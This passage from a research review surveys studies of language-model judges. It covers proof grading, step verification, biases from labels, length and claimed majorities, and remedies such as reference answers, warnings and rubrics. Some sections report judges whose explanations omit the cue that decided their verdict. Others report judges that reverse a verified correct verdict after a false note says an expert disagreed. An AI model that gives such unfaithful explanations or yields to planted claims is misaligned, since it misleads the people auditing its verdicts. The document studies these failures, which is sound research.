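|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | −0.01 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.30 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +0.63 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +0.73 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.82 | 2.20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +3.90 | +3.16 | 3.21 |

Every judge marked too generously without help, and GPT-4o and Llama, the two without reasoning training, still did so with help. Nearly all of Llama's error came from leniency.

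The best set-up, which Ma and colleagues call ProofGrader, gives o3 a reference solution and a marking scheme and takes the median of five marks. It marked 10.8% of the solutions more than one point too high and 12.2% more than one point too low. These similar rates are evidence against the idea that judges are simply lenient, at least for a strong judge with a reference solution.

Ma and colleagues read 50 of the solutions on which ProofGrader and the experts differed widely. When ProofGrader gave too much credit, it had often treated a fatal gap as a small omission. One solution by DeepSeek-R1 relied on the claim that an expression is never negative, which simple counterexamples refute. ProofGrader treated this as a missing justification and gave partial credit, although the method fails without the claim. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an elaborate argument about paths but never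 checked that the paths do not cross, and ProofGrader gave credit for the structure.

When ProofGrader gave too little credit, it had often marked down a sound argument for a minor slip. DeepSeek-R1 began one solution with wrong equations, then started again and reached a valid proof. The experts marked the final proof, but ProofGrader also counted the abandoned attempt against the solution. In a geometry solution, o3 mislabelled one point, and ProofGrader treated everything that depended on that point as unproven.

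Removing the reference solution and marking scheme raised o3's marks for weak proofs (0 to 2 points) by 1.7 points and lowered its marks for strong proofs (5 to 7 points) by 0.8. It seems to have moved marks towards the middle because it could not tell how close a proof was to complete. The average shift looks like leniency because few of the proofs were strong. Even the best solver scored 6 or more on fewer than 30% of the problems.

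Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested newer judges on planted mistakes. They took reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US national Olympiad and damaged them to fit target marks, for example by applying a lemma without justification. Two experts marked the 48 resulting proofs. The study measures agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that punishes large disagreements more than small ones:

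$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{49}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the number of proofs that received mark $i$ from one marker and $j$ from the other, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected by chance. The root-mean-square error in the table is an average that gives extra weight to large errors. Each judge had a reference and a marking scheme, and its mark is the most common mark from 16 attempts.

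| Marker | QWK | Root-mean-square error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts, compared with each other | 0.76 | 1.09 | ±0.08 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | 2.13 | −0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | 2.50 | +1.38 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | 3.04 | +1.81 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.28 | 3.05 | +2.15 |

No judge in the wider set reached 0.70 with a reference and scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them. The comparison used only 48 proofs, so the best judge's distance from the experts is uncertain, but the other judges' distances are too large to be explained by chance.

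Gemini 3 Pro did worse than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much cheaper model. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, similarly found that, with a reference proof and a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and gpt-oss-120B agreed with human pass or fail decisions on a sample of 200 proofs about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of Subramanian's decision models also caught up with GPT-5.6 on JudgeBench once they had reference answers.

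Ospanov and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 write near-miss proofs, criticising and revising each one until its errors fitted a target mark. Experts' marks on 50 of these proofs agreed well with the targets (QWK 0.78). Judges scored 0.07 higher on the generated proofs than on the human-made ones, so the mistakes people planted were somewhat harder to catch. On the generated proofs, Qwen3.5-27B with thinking switched off marked 1.5 points too high with a reference and 3.4 points too low without one. The direction of a judge's error can thus depend on what the prompt contains.

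### Checking a solution step by step

A judge can give the right final mark by luck, so *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) asks judges to label every step of a solution. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to recent competition problems. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps, of which 780 were wrong.

Pandit and colleagues report the ordinary average $A$ and the harmonic mean $F$ of two shares: right steps that the judge accepts and wrong steps that it catches. The two shares are therefore

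$$A \pm \sqrt{A(A-F)}$$

The table assigns the larger share to the right steps, since the judges' usual failing was to accept too much.

| Judge | Trained to reason | Wrong steps caught | Right steps accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | yes | 79% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 79% | 88% |
| o3 | yes | 62% | 95% |
| Qwen3-235B | yes | 48% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | yes | 44% | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 38% | 93% |
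| Qwen3-32B | yes | 36% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | no | 15% | 97% |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 14% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | no | 10% | 98% |

o3 caught more than four times as many wrong steps as GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in the same month. The two models differ in more than reasoning training, but the gap is far larger than any that size produced. Among the Qwen3 models, the share of wrong steps caught did not rise steadily with size. The 32B model caught no more than the 8B model, while a 30B model that uses only about 3 billion parameters at each step caught 46%, almost as many as the 235B model. The older Qwen2.5 models caught 13%, 33% and 15% at 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters.

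Longer thinking also helped. The harmonic mean for gpt-oss-120B rose from 61.5 at its low reasoning setting to 74.6 at its high setting. For the smaller gpt-oss-20B, a single high-effort attempt improved results, but combining up to 16 low-effort attempts by majority vote gave almost no gain. Longer thinking seems to help a judge find errors, even though Kraishan found that it did not weaken anchoring.

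The catch rates slightly overstate how well the good judges find mistakes. Any step that builds on an earlier mistake also counts as wrong, so a judge that finds the first mistake can reject the steps that build on it without checking them. GPT-5's harmonic mean was 85.8 for labelling all steps but 69.7 for naming the first wrong step.

Stronger models' mistakes were harder to catch. The three models that wrote the solutions also judged them, and each caught Claude Sonnet 4's errors more easily than those of the two stronger models. ProofGrader, which runs on o3, differed from the experts by more than a point on 28.9% of the solutions by o3, the best solver. That was the highest share for any model's solutions. These results support Tu and colleagues' suspicion that improvements in the models being judged can cancel out improvements in the judges.

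### Newer judges and harder proofs

Language-model judges are now much closer to the experts on competition problems. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 mini eight times on each Hard2Verify solution and rejected a step if any run did. This caught about 90% of the wrong steps, but the figure is not directly comparable with GPT-5's 79%, because pooling runs this way can only add rejections, including false ones. Plain judging did clearly worse on 100 research papers whose authors later corrected errors in them.

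The most demanding comparison is *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026). Mathematicians checked 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral problems, located the errors and separated fatal errors from repairable slips. Each judge had to give a verdict and explain it, and another model compared the explanation with the experts'.

| Judge | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected with a sound explanation | Valid proofs accepted |
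|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 73.3% | 55.1% | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 50.8% | 66.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 39.1% | 94.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 96.4% |

GPT-5.5 accepted fewer invalid proofs than GPT-5.2 and also rejected fewer valid ones, so its improvement did not come only from being stricter. It still accepted about a quarter of the invalid proofs, and it gave no sound explanation for about a quarter of its correct rejections. Its errors were nearly balanced between the two types, as ProofGrader's were. When it rejected valid proofs, it was nearly always because it was too strict about conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or notation. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62% of the invalid proofs, which resembles the optimism towards weak research proposals that Ho and colleagues found.

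These figures probably understate how well judges perform on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which a smaller checking model gave inconsistent verdicts and dropped those that were easy for it. This selection makes the set useful for comparing strong judges, but its percentages cannot be compared with Hard2Verify's to measure progress.

*Ramanujan Challenge Results* (October 2026) describes a stricter grading procedure that cut the number of wrongly accepted written proofs by a factor of up to 2.5. It also rejected more sound proofs, and its overall agreement with human markers did not improve.

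### Fluent writing or difficult mathematics

Marks on real proofs show how often judges miss models' errors, but not why. Ma and colleagues examined the 20 solutions on which o3's marks with and without help differed most, by at least 4 points. Of these, 80% were polished but contained a basic logical error. For example, o3 gave one solution to a problem from the Putnam, a US university competition, 7 points without help and 1 point with it. But most solutions by strong models are polished, including those that judges mark correctly. We cannot tell from the 80% whether polish misled o3 without knowing how common polish is among correctly marked solutions.

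Difficulty could explain the same cases. Without help, o3's marks were 1.4 points higher than its marks with help on problems it could not solve, and 0.9 points lower on problems it could. Ma and colleagues conclude that a judge struggles to assess progress on a problem it cannot solve. That is plausible, but other models also tend to write bad proofs for the problems o3 fails, so difficulty and proof quality vary together. The hardest cases in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) combine difficulty with misleading surface cues, since they put false mathematics that the judge does not know into a rigorous-looking form.

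Kong and colleagues compared how well eleven models wrote and judged proofs on 31 doctoral problems. The better provers were also better at rejecting invalid proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78), which suggests that mathematical ability helps with this. But they tended to accept fewer valid proofs, so skill at proving hardly predicted overall judging quality (0.21).

Only 2 of GPT-5.5's 94 failed proofs failed because of an incomplete argument or a wrong reference to an earlier step, but such faults account for 25 of the 112 invalid proofs it accepted. It can evidently overlook errors in others' proofs that it avoids in its own. Similarly, GPT-4 in 2023 accepted wrong answers to problems it could solve. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because the proofs GPT-5.5 judged came from several models, some of which make these errors more often. To separate the effects of polish and difficulty,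 experts would have to write the same flawed proof in a plain and a polished version, at several levels of difficulty, and give both to the same judges.

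## Whether judges' explanations mention the cue that moved them

A surface cue may decide a judge's verdict while the explanation reads like a fair assessment of the answers. For anyone auditing a judge, this matters more than the opposite mismatch, a right verdict with bad reasons, which GPT-5.5 gave in about a quarter of its correct rejections of invalid proofs. Judges usually return a sentence or two of explanation, and reasoning-trained judges also write at length before they answer. If either text reliably mentioned the cue, a developer could find the affected verdicts by reading it.

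In 2024, Ye and colleagues found that judges' explanations mentioned a preference for citations but not the influence of a note saying that an answer was a refined version of an earlier one.

### Labels that go unmentioned

Two papers from one research group measure how often a judge mentions a label that moves its verdicts. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a set of plain-language explanations by Reddit users, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. They added a sentence to the prompt giving each text an invented source (a human, an expert, a language model or unknown) or date (1950 or 2025), then swapped the labels and asked again. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) extended the test to six judges and to labels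 for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education.

Both papers define the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that change after the swap, but they calculate a net difference, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. For example, GPT-4o chose the first explanation 72% of the time when its label was 2025 and the other's was 1950, and 42% of the time with the dates swapped, a shift of 30 points. The acknowledgement rate is the share of all the judges' explanations that explicitly mention the label.

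| Judge | Date: shift on stories | Date mentioned, stories | Date mentioned, factual answers | Education: shift on stories | Education mentioned, stories | Education mentioned, factual answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 0% | 8 | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 0% | 19 | 3% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 46% | 35 | 6.5% | 58% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 57% | 74 | 13% | 76% |
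| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 0% | 65 | 1.5% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 | 0% | 0% | 46 | 5.5% | 7% |

All the shifts in the table favour the newer text or the educated author. Source labels also shifted judgements. On factual answers, GPT-4o shifted 18 points towards an expert and 7 towards a human, each compared with an unknown source. Its explanations never mentioned the source, and no judge's did so in more than 2% of cases. In the 2025 paper, the acknowledgement rate was zero for both judges under every label. GPT-4o's results are almost the same in the two papers, probably because the group reused them, so the later paper is not an independent replication.

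Even a fully candid judge would not mention a label that made no difference to its verdict, so these rates should be compared with how often the labels changed verdicts. The judges ran with randomness switched off, so the shift gives a minimum for how often that happened. A shift of 30 points means that in at least 30 of the 100 pairs, GPT-4o chose whichever text had the 2025 label, both before and after the labels were swapped. In each of those pairs, one of the two verdicts must differ from the one GPT-4o would have given without labels. The dates therefore changed at least 30 of its 200 verdicts, or 15%, but none of the 200 explanations mentions them. By the same reasoning, dates changed at least 35% of Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts on stories, and its explanations never mention them either.

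An explanation that omits the cue does not show that the judge was hiding it. The prompt for factual answers told judges to consider "correctness and clarity" and to give the verdict first, then a brief reason. That format asks for a justification in terms of quality, and a reason written after the verdict can't have produced it. The stated reason may even be true, since a judge can correctly call one story slightly clearer when the date is what decided the verdict.

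On average, judges mentioned the labels in 10% of their explanations for factual answers and 2% for stories, though the average shift was larger for stories (23 points against 18). The type of task may explain the difference in mentions. A date or an author's education is some evidence that a factual answer is accurate, so a judge can respectably cite it, but it is little evidence of a story's quality. Marioriyad and colleagues also suggest that open-weight models are more transparent than closed ones. Only the results for Gemma and Qwen support that, since Llama, which is also open, never mentioned the dates and rarely mentioned education.

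### Mentioning a cue without following it

Mentioning a cue does not prove that it affected the verdict either. Qwen3-235B referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations of factual verdicts and Gemma 3 27B did so in 25%, yet their verdicts shifted by −3 and 0 points, respectively. The cue may have moved some verdicts in opposite directions, but there is no sign of a systematic preference.

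Citations show the same gap in newer judges. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) added source labels or blocks of evidence to one of two copies of answers to factual and financial questions. The substance was unchanged, so the right verdict was a tie. On the factual questions, GPT-5.5 chose the copy with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. These citations resemble what search-based assistants normally display, unlike the invented ones that judges marked down in the rerun of CALM.

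When a judge chose the copy with citations, its explanation almost always used words such as "source" or "citation". Judges acknowledged this cue far more often than they acknowledged dates or authors, perhaps because support from sources counts as a legitimate reason to prefer an answer. But GPT-5.5 used the same words in 96.5% of the explanations for its ties on factual questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 40.1%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that noticing a cue differs from using it. They treat their keyword count only as supporting evidence because it can't establish what caused a verdict.

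### Reasoning written before the verdict

A reasoning-trained judge writes before it decides, so a cue that influences its decision has more chance to appear in the text. The clearest measurement comes from question answering rather than judging. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) tested models with hints such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". When a hint changed a model's answer, R1 described the hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's model without reasoning training.

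Wang and colleagues found that a claimed majority lowered R1's accuracy on preference pairs by 20 points, and they also read some of its reasoning. In their example, the question is what Corelli has a passion for. Both answers give music and romance, but answer A adds that the context supports this, and the prompt claims that 90% of people prefer A. R1 first reasons that the facts are the same, so completeness should decide. It then mentions the majority and considers what it might have missed. It credits A with context and evidence, faults B for merely stating facts, and chooses A, which Wang and colleagues count as wrong. They describe this as a judge rebuilding its criteria to fit the majority while maintaining an illusion of independence.

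There is little evidence for that reading. The paper prints one condensed example for each of three cues, with stage labels added by the researchers, and does not report how many other traces follow the same pattern. The Corelli example is also ambiguous. R1 chose completeness as its criterion before it mentioned the majority, and A is arguably the more complete answer, so R1 might have picked A without the majority claim. A trace of the same comparison without that claim would help settle this.

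R1 mentions the cue in all three examples. In one, from the distraction test, it calls the sentence about hiking unrelated, speculates that the prompt contains a typo, loses track of the question and picks the wrong answer. But the examples can't show how often R1 mentions a cue, because Wang and colleagues chose them to illustrate how a bias forms, which a trace that never mentioned the cue would not have done.

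### Reaching the right conclusion and then deferring

In November 2026, a much larger study by Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested judges that can run code, query databases and inspect files to check whether another AI system completed a task. They added a false note that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had migrated and still marked the run as a failure.

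To find out why, Brown and colleagues had three models sort each overturned verdict into one of three groups by majority vote. The models were given the judge's record with the note, its record without the note and the correct verdict. In "over-trust", the judge investigates as before, reaches the same conclusion and then reverses it to match the note. In "hallucination", it invents evidence or a requirement to justify the change. In "under-investigation", it stops at the first sign that the note is right. Over-trust accounted for 75% of the overturned verdicts of Claude Opus 4.7 and 67% of those of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Those of Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B were spread more evenly across the three groups.

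This is better evidence for the pattern that Wang and colleagues described, and it suggests that strong judges' failures are often visible. A reader who finds "all rows migrated" followed by a failing verdict can see a problem without knowing the answer. Invented evidence is harder to catch because the reader must check it against the files, and a search that stopped early may look complete unless the reader can compare it with the other record. One weakness of the sorting is that Opus 4.7 helped classify its own failures, since it was one of the three models that did the sorting and also broke three-way ties.

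The note overturned more of the Claude judges' verdicts in runs with more steps (correlations of 0.21 and 0.23), whereas it overturned fewer of the two open models' verdicts in longer runs. Difficult tasks may both take more steps and make a judge easier to sway, so the Claude correlations do not show that extra investigation does harm.

### Length described as detail

An explanation can also reflect a cue without naming it, by presenting it as a virtue of the answer. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this on a new set of 1,000 summaries with five open judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most of their tests, one language model wrote both summaries in a pair as paraphrases of the same content. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. The researchers then padded one summary with redundant text, or rewrote it in a more assertive tone,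 and checked whether the judges' explanations described padding as "detail" and assertiveness as "precision".

They compared three prompts. The ordinary prompt asked for a verdict and a short explanation. The second told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The third, their remedy, made the judge write notes on each criterion with quotations, then score the summaries using only those notes, which it could no longer change. The table gives the range across the five judges.

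| Prompt | Shift towards padded summary | Explanations that echo the padding | Shift towards assertive summary | Explanations that echo the tone | Ties with no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 to 11 points | 30–55% | 4 to 11 points | 48–67% | 0% |
| Criteria | 9 to 14 points | 48–70% | 8 to 14 points | 50–70% | 71–84% |
| Evidence fixed first | 0 to 2 points | 15–26% | 0 to 2 points | 18–26% | 82–94% |

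The criteria made the problem worse. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that criteria such as fluency over-reward an assertive tone, and completeness may do the same for length. A structured explanation then looks more rigorous because each criterion has its own justification, even though the cue still affects the judgement through one of those criteria. All five judges are small models, so this result may not hold for a judge that recognises padding.

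Fixing the evidence first reduced both the shifts and the echoes. It counters the sequence in Wang and colleagues' example because a judge can't revise its notes once it starts to lean towards an answer. The many ties complicate the comparison, though. Judges picked a winner in only 6 to 18 of every 100 verdicts, so a shift of 2 points may be a sizeable share of those. Ties are correct for near-identical summaries, but Tapwal and colleagues don't separately report how the remedy performs when one summary is clearly better, so it may also hide real differences.

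The study is also limited because it used an automatic comparison of wording to decide which explanations echoed a cue, and it reports no confidence intervals. The researchers also labelled the summaries as coming from a language model or an older extractive method, but those results are hard to interpret. Under the ordinary prompt, the judges preferred summary 1 in 75% to 100% of cases whether the labels were correct or swapped, so they can't simply have followed the labels.

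### Reading as an audit

Discarding every verdict whose explanation mentions a cue would remove too few verdicts in some cases and too many in others. Searching Claude 3 Haiku's explanations of its story verdicts for dates would remove none of those verdicts, although the dates changed at least a third of them. Searching Qwen3-235B's explanations of its factual verdicts for ethnicity would remove almost half, although the ethnicity label had no measurable net effect.

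Measured acknowledgement rates also depend on which model labels the explanations. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) used two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, to label whether the same reasoning traces openly committed to a preference stated in the prompt. GPT-5.6-Luna's labels produced a higher rate than Claude Haiku 4.5's for every tested model. Comparing rates from different studies is therefore risky, since a judge may appear to acknowledge cues more often only because a different model labelled its explanations.

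Changing a cue and asking the judge again can show whether the cue affects its decision, even if the explanation never mentions it, but someone has to guess which cue to change. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates the guessing for model decisions in general. One model proposes factors that might matter, and the system varies each one in the input and flags those that shift decisions but rarely appear in the written reasoning. Developers can also find cues to test by reading that reasoning. For instance, after seeing R1's confusion over a hiking trip, a developer could remove the sentence about the trip and run the comparison again.

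## Trials of countermeasures and what they show about causes

Changing a cue and running the judge again shows that the cue affects its verdict, but not why. Remedies can help explain why, because each one assumes a cause. If a judge follows style because it can't tell which answer is right, giving it a reference answer should remove the effect. If it can tell but doesn't use that ability, a warning should be enough. Suppose the judge's score is $s = aq + bc$, where $q$ is the answer's quality and $c$ is the strength of the cue. The reference raises $a$, the weight on quality, and the warning lowers $b$, the weight on the cue.

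### Giving the judge the right answer

In Subramanian's RM-Bench results, which test the first remedy, Jev 1.14 lost accuracy when wrong answers were elaborate, but not when it was given reference answers from GPT-5.6. The table gives the accuracy of Jev and of Kev-4B, a decision model that lost about twice as many points as Jev without a reference.

| Model and method | Right answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate | Last minus first |
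|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B, compares the two answers | 87.6% | 80.9% | 61.6% | −26.0 |
| Kev-4B, scores each answer separately | 74.9% | 70.4% | 62.7% | −12.2 |
| Kev-4B, checks against a reference | 81.6% | 83.9% | 83.6% | +1.9 |
| Jev 1.14, compares the two answers | 88.7% | 87.1% | 75.8% | −12.9 |
| Jev 1.14, checks against a reference | 89.7% | 90.1% | 89.6% | −0.1 |

The reference removed the style effect in both models. It also made Kev-4B less accurate when the right answer was the elaborate one, so some of the model's earlier successes there probably came from style. Without a reference, scoring the answers separately halved Kev-4B's loss, but the model did no better when the wrong answer was the elaborate one. The loss shrank only because the model did much worse on the other pairs.

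Both models give only verdicts, and Subramanian gave no references to the four ordinary judges, so the study can't show whether references would also stop Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-5.6 from favouring elaborate wrong answers. The two models may also still have a bias towards elaborate answers that didn't affect their verdicts when they had a reference. That bias could reappear on requests with no single right answer, where references worked badly anyway. On RewardBench 2's precise-instruction questions, Kev-4B chose the best of four answers 28% of the time with a reference and 50% with a checklist. Guessing would give 25%.

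Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, gave full language-model judges reference answers, most of them written by GPT-4o. They tested 11 open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on five sets of answer pairs. Average accuracy rose from 73.7% to 79.1%. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer is superficially appealing, it rose from 67.8% to 74.9%. Their prompt explained in detail how to use the reference. An older prompt that included a reference without this explanation raised average accuracy by only about 2 points.

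Even with the reference, a quarter of the adversarial verdicts were still wrong, so a full judge that compares two answers does not lose its weakness as completely as Kev-4B did. The comparison is loose because Shi and colleagues measured accuracy, not the loss caused by length or layout.

They also used such verdicts to train Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with each model judging its own answers. References raised scores by an average of 5.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.6 on Arena-Hard over the same training without them. Model judges score both benchmarks, so part of the gain could come from a closer fit to what such judges score highly.

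### The judge's own answer as the reference

In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), the judge answered each question itself and then used its answer as the reference for grading others. It became more accurate on questions it had answered correctly and less accurate on the rest, because a wrong reference leads it to reject right answers. We should expect this pattern if the judge's errors come from missing knowledge.

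Shi and colleagues' results on adversarial pairs suggest a second cause. With the same prompt, the judges scored 66.7% using references they had written themselves and 66.3% using GPT-4o's, compared with 61.7% for a simpler prompt with no reference. GPT-4o's greater knowledge did not improve the scores. These pairs test whether an answer does what the user asked, which rarely requires specialist knowledge, so the benefit probably came from working through the request before seeing other answers.

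*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with false ones that contradicted what the judges had learned in training, and the judges often did not grade by them. A reference may therefore help least when a judge is confident in a wrong answer, which is when it is most needed. But the test used false references, and judges may be more likely to follow a true one that contradicts them.

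### Material the judge never saw

A judge cannot detect some errors from the answer alone, however much it knows. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) give an example in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not give the cost. A judge that saw only this careful reply found no error in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price per square foot.

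Kumar and colleagues varied the information available to three judges whose prices differed 10- to 17-fold. On a benchmark of claims that should follow from a source text, the judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it, where 0.5 is chance. Thus, larger size and reasoning training can reduce errors caused by missing knowledge, but they cannot remove errors caused by missing material, so the two causes need to be separated.

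More context doesn't always help a judge. For news summaries, giving the judge only a correct reference summary worked no better than giving it nothing extra (0.552 against 0.565). When the judge also had the article, adding the reference summary cancelled 82% of the precision gained from the article. A story has many acceptable summaries, and a judge given one of them may treat every difference from it as an error. This probably also explains why references hurt on RewardBench 2.

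### Warnings, worked examples and self-review

Wang and colleagues tested three prompts on the five models from their study of reasoning and bias. The warning prompt named each bias, for instance telling the judge not to let popular opinion sway it. The worked-examples prompt gave five solved questions per bias, with an analysis of why the cue should not matter. The self-review prompt asked the judge to check its own reasoning and mentioned no particular bias. They used one preference set, Truthy, and the ten-option chemistry questions. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five models.

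| Cue and questions | No cue | Cue | Cue and warning | Cue and self-review | Cue and worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed majority, preference pairs | 64 | 47 | 66 | 57 | 74 |
| Claimed majority, chemistry | 50 | 50 | 48 | 58 | 54 |
| Claimed authority, preference pairs | 65 | 64 | 66 | 65 | 78 |
| Claimed authority, chemistry | 55 | 39 | 53 | 55 | 51 |

The largest average gains are 19 points for warnings, 27 for worked examples and 16 for self-review. If inattention causes the errors, a warning should bring accuracy back to about the level without the cue, and it did so in two rows.

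The worked examples may have taught the judges to avoid whichever answer was endorsed. In the printed examples, the majority and the professor always back a wrong option, and in the test the cue was always attached to a wrong answer. With the examples, the judges scored 10 points higher on preference pairs with a claimed majority than they had without any cue. The authority cue had lowered scores by only 1 point, but the examples raised them by 14. To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues would need to attach the majority to the right answer. They also didn't try the prompts on questions without a cue, so some of the self-review gains may be general gains in accuracy.

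With a claimed majority, worked examples raised the average chemistry score from 50% to 54%, but that gain depends on one odd figure. Llama 3.3 rose from 43% to 81%, although it scored only 35% without the cue, and 81% is also R1's score in the same column. Without Llama, the average fell by 5 points. Wang and colleagues say self-review suits reasoning models especially well, but on chemistry the two reasoning models gained no more from it than the other three (about 8 points with a majority and 16 with a professor).

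None of the prompts did much to reduce the effect of answer order. Warnings changed average accuracy by at most 2 points, and worked examples lowered it by 1 to 5. Order and style effects also persisted when Lukassen and colleagues told judges to ignore order and length, and when Subramanian told them not to reward length or formatting. Neither study ran the same judges without the instruction, so the effects might have been larger without it.

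A judge can recognise and set aside a claim that a majority or a professor backs an answer, because the claim is a statement in the prompt. It can't do the same with order and polish, which are part of any text it reads. Warnings don't always work even against statements, though. Hwang and colleagues found that a counter-prompt helped against some persuasive phrases but not others.

An instruction about length can also reduce agreement with people. Shi and colleagues' prompt without a reference asked judges to consider factuality and verbosity. It beat LLMBar's standard prompt by 6 points on the adversarial pairs but trailed it by 4 on MT-Bench, which uses human preferences as labels. The prompts differ in other ways, but a human preference for fuller answers would produce this pattern.

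### Both orders, a rubric and reasoning

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik) compares nine strategies on five judges. The strongest strategy combined three of them. The judge scored each answer against five criteria, reasoned step by step, and did this twice with the answers in opposite orders. If the two verdicts disagreed, Soumik recorded a tie. The table shows percentage agreement with the labels.

| Judge | MT-Bench, plain prompt | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain prompt | LLMBar, combined | LLMBar, reasoning only |
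|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 78.0 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 81.0 | 83.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 53.5 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 65.3 | 76.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 76.5 | 83.5 |

Claude gained 11.5 points on MT-Bench, Flash 7.5 and Llama 4.5, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed. Llama's gain is not statistically significant after correction for the 20 comparisons Soumik made.

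Much of this has little to do with bias. Experts declared a tie on 24% of these MT-Bench pairs, and Soumik counted a verdict as right only if it matched the label exactly. Flash called a tie 4% of the time with the plain prompt and 16% with the combined one, so it could match more of the tie labels, which it had almost always missed. On LLMBar, one answer is always better, so every tie is an error, and Llama scored 13 points lower with the combined strategy. Position bias was at most 0.04 before any remedy, so swapping the answer order had little to correct.

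The tie rule causes the harm here, not the second request. Subramanian averaged Kev-4B's probabilities over both orders instead of applying the tie rule, and gained 1.8 to 5.5 points on all four pairwise benchmarks.

The strategies did little to reduce style bias. Reasoning step by step reduced the preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude, but with the combined prompt the figures were 0.74 and 0.73. The preference for expanded answers increased in four of the five judges, and GPT-4o went from neutral (−0.04) to +0.28. With 50 pairs, no single change is certain. But the increase is plausible because the rubric includes completeness and depth of reasoning, and Tapwal and colleagues had already found that judges used such criteria to justify preferring padded answers. So a prompt can raise agreement with human labels while making a bias worse.

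### Panels of judges

If each judge had its own biases, combining several should cancel them out. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of combining judges, using GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and a Qwen model distilled from R1.

In a debate, one judge scores two answers, a critic argues for a different verdict, and the judge may revise. When DeepSeek-V3 debated itself on MT-Bench, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped fell from 82% to 72% after one round. For padding, the share fell from 75% to 69%. Later rounds brought little recovery. Every pairing of judge and critic became less consistent, but the measure also counts verdicts that change by chance. Two debates on the identical prompt would also end differently more often than two single verdicts, because a debate has more steps at which a verdict can change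 and the critic's job is to disagree.

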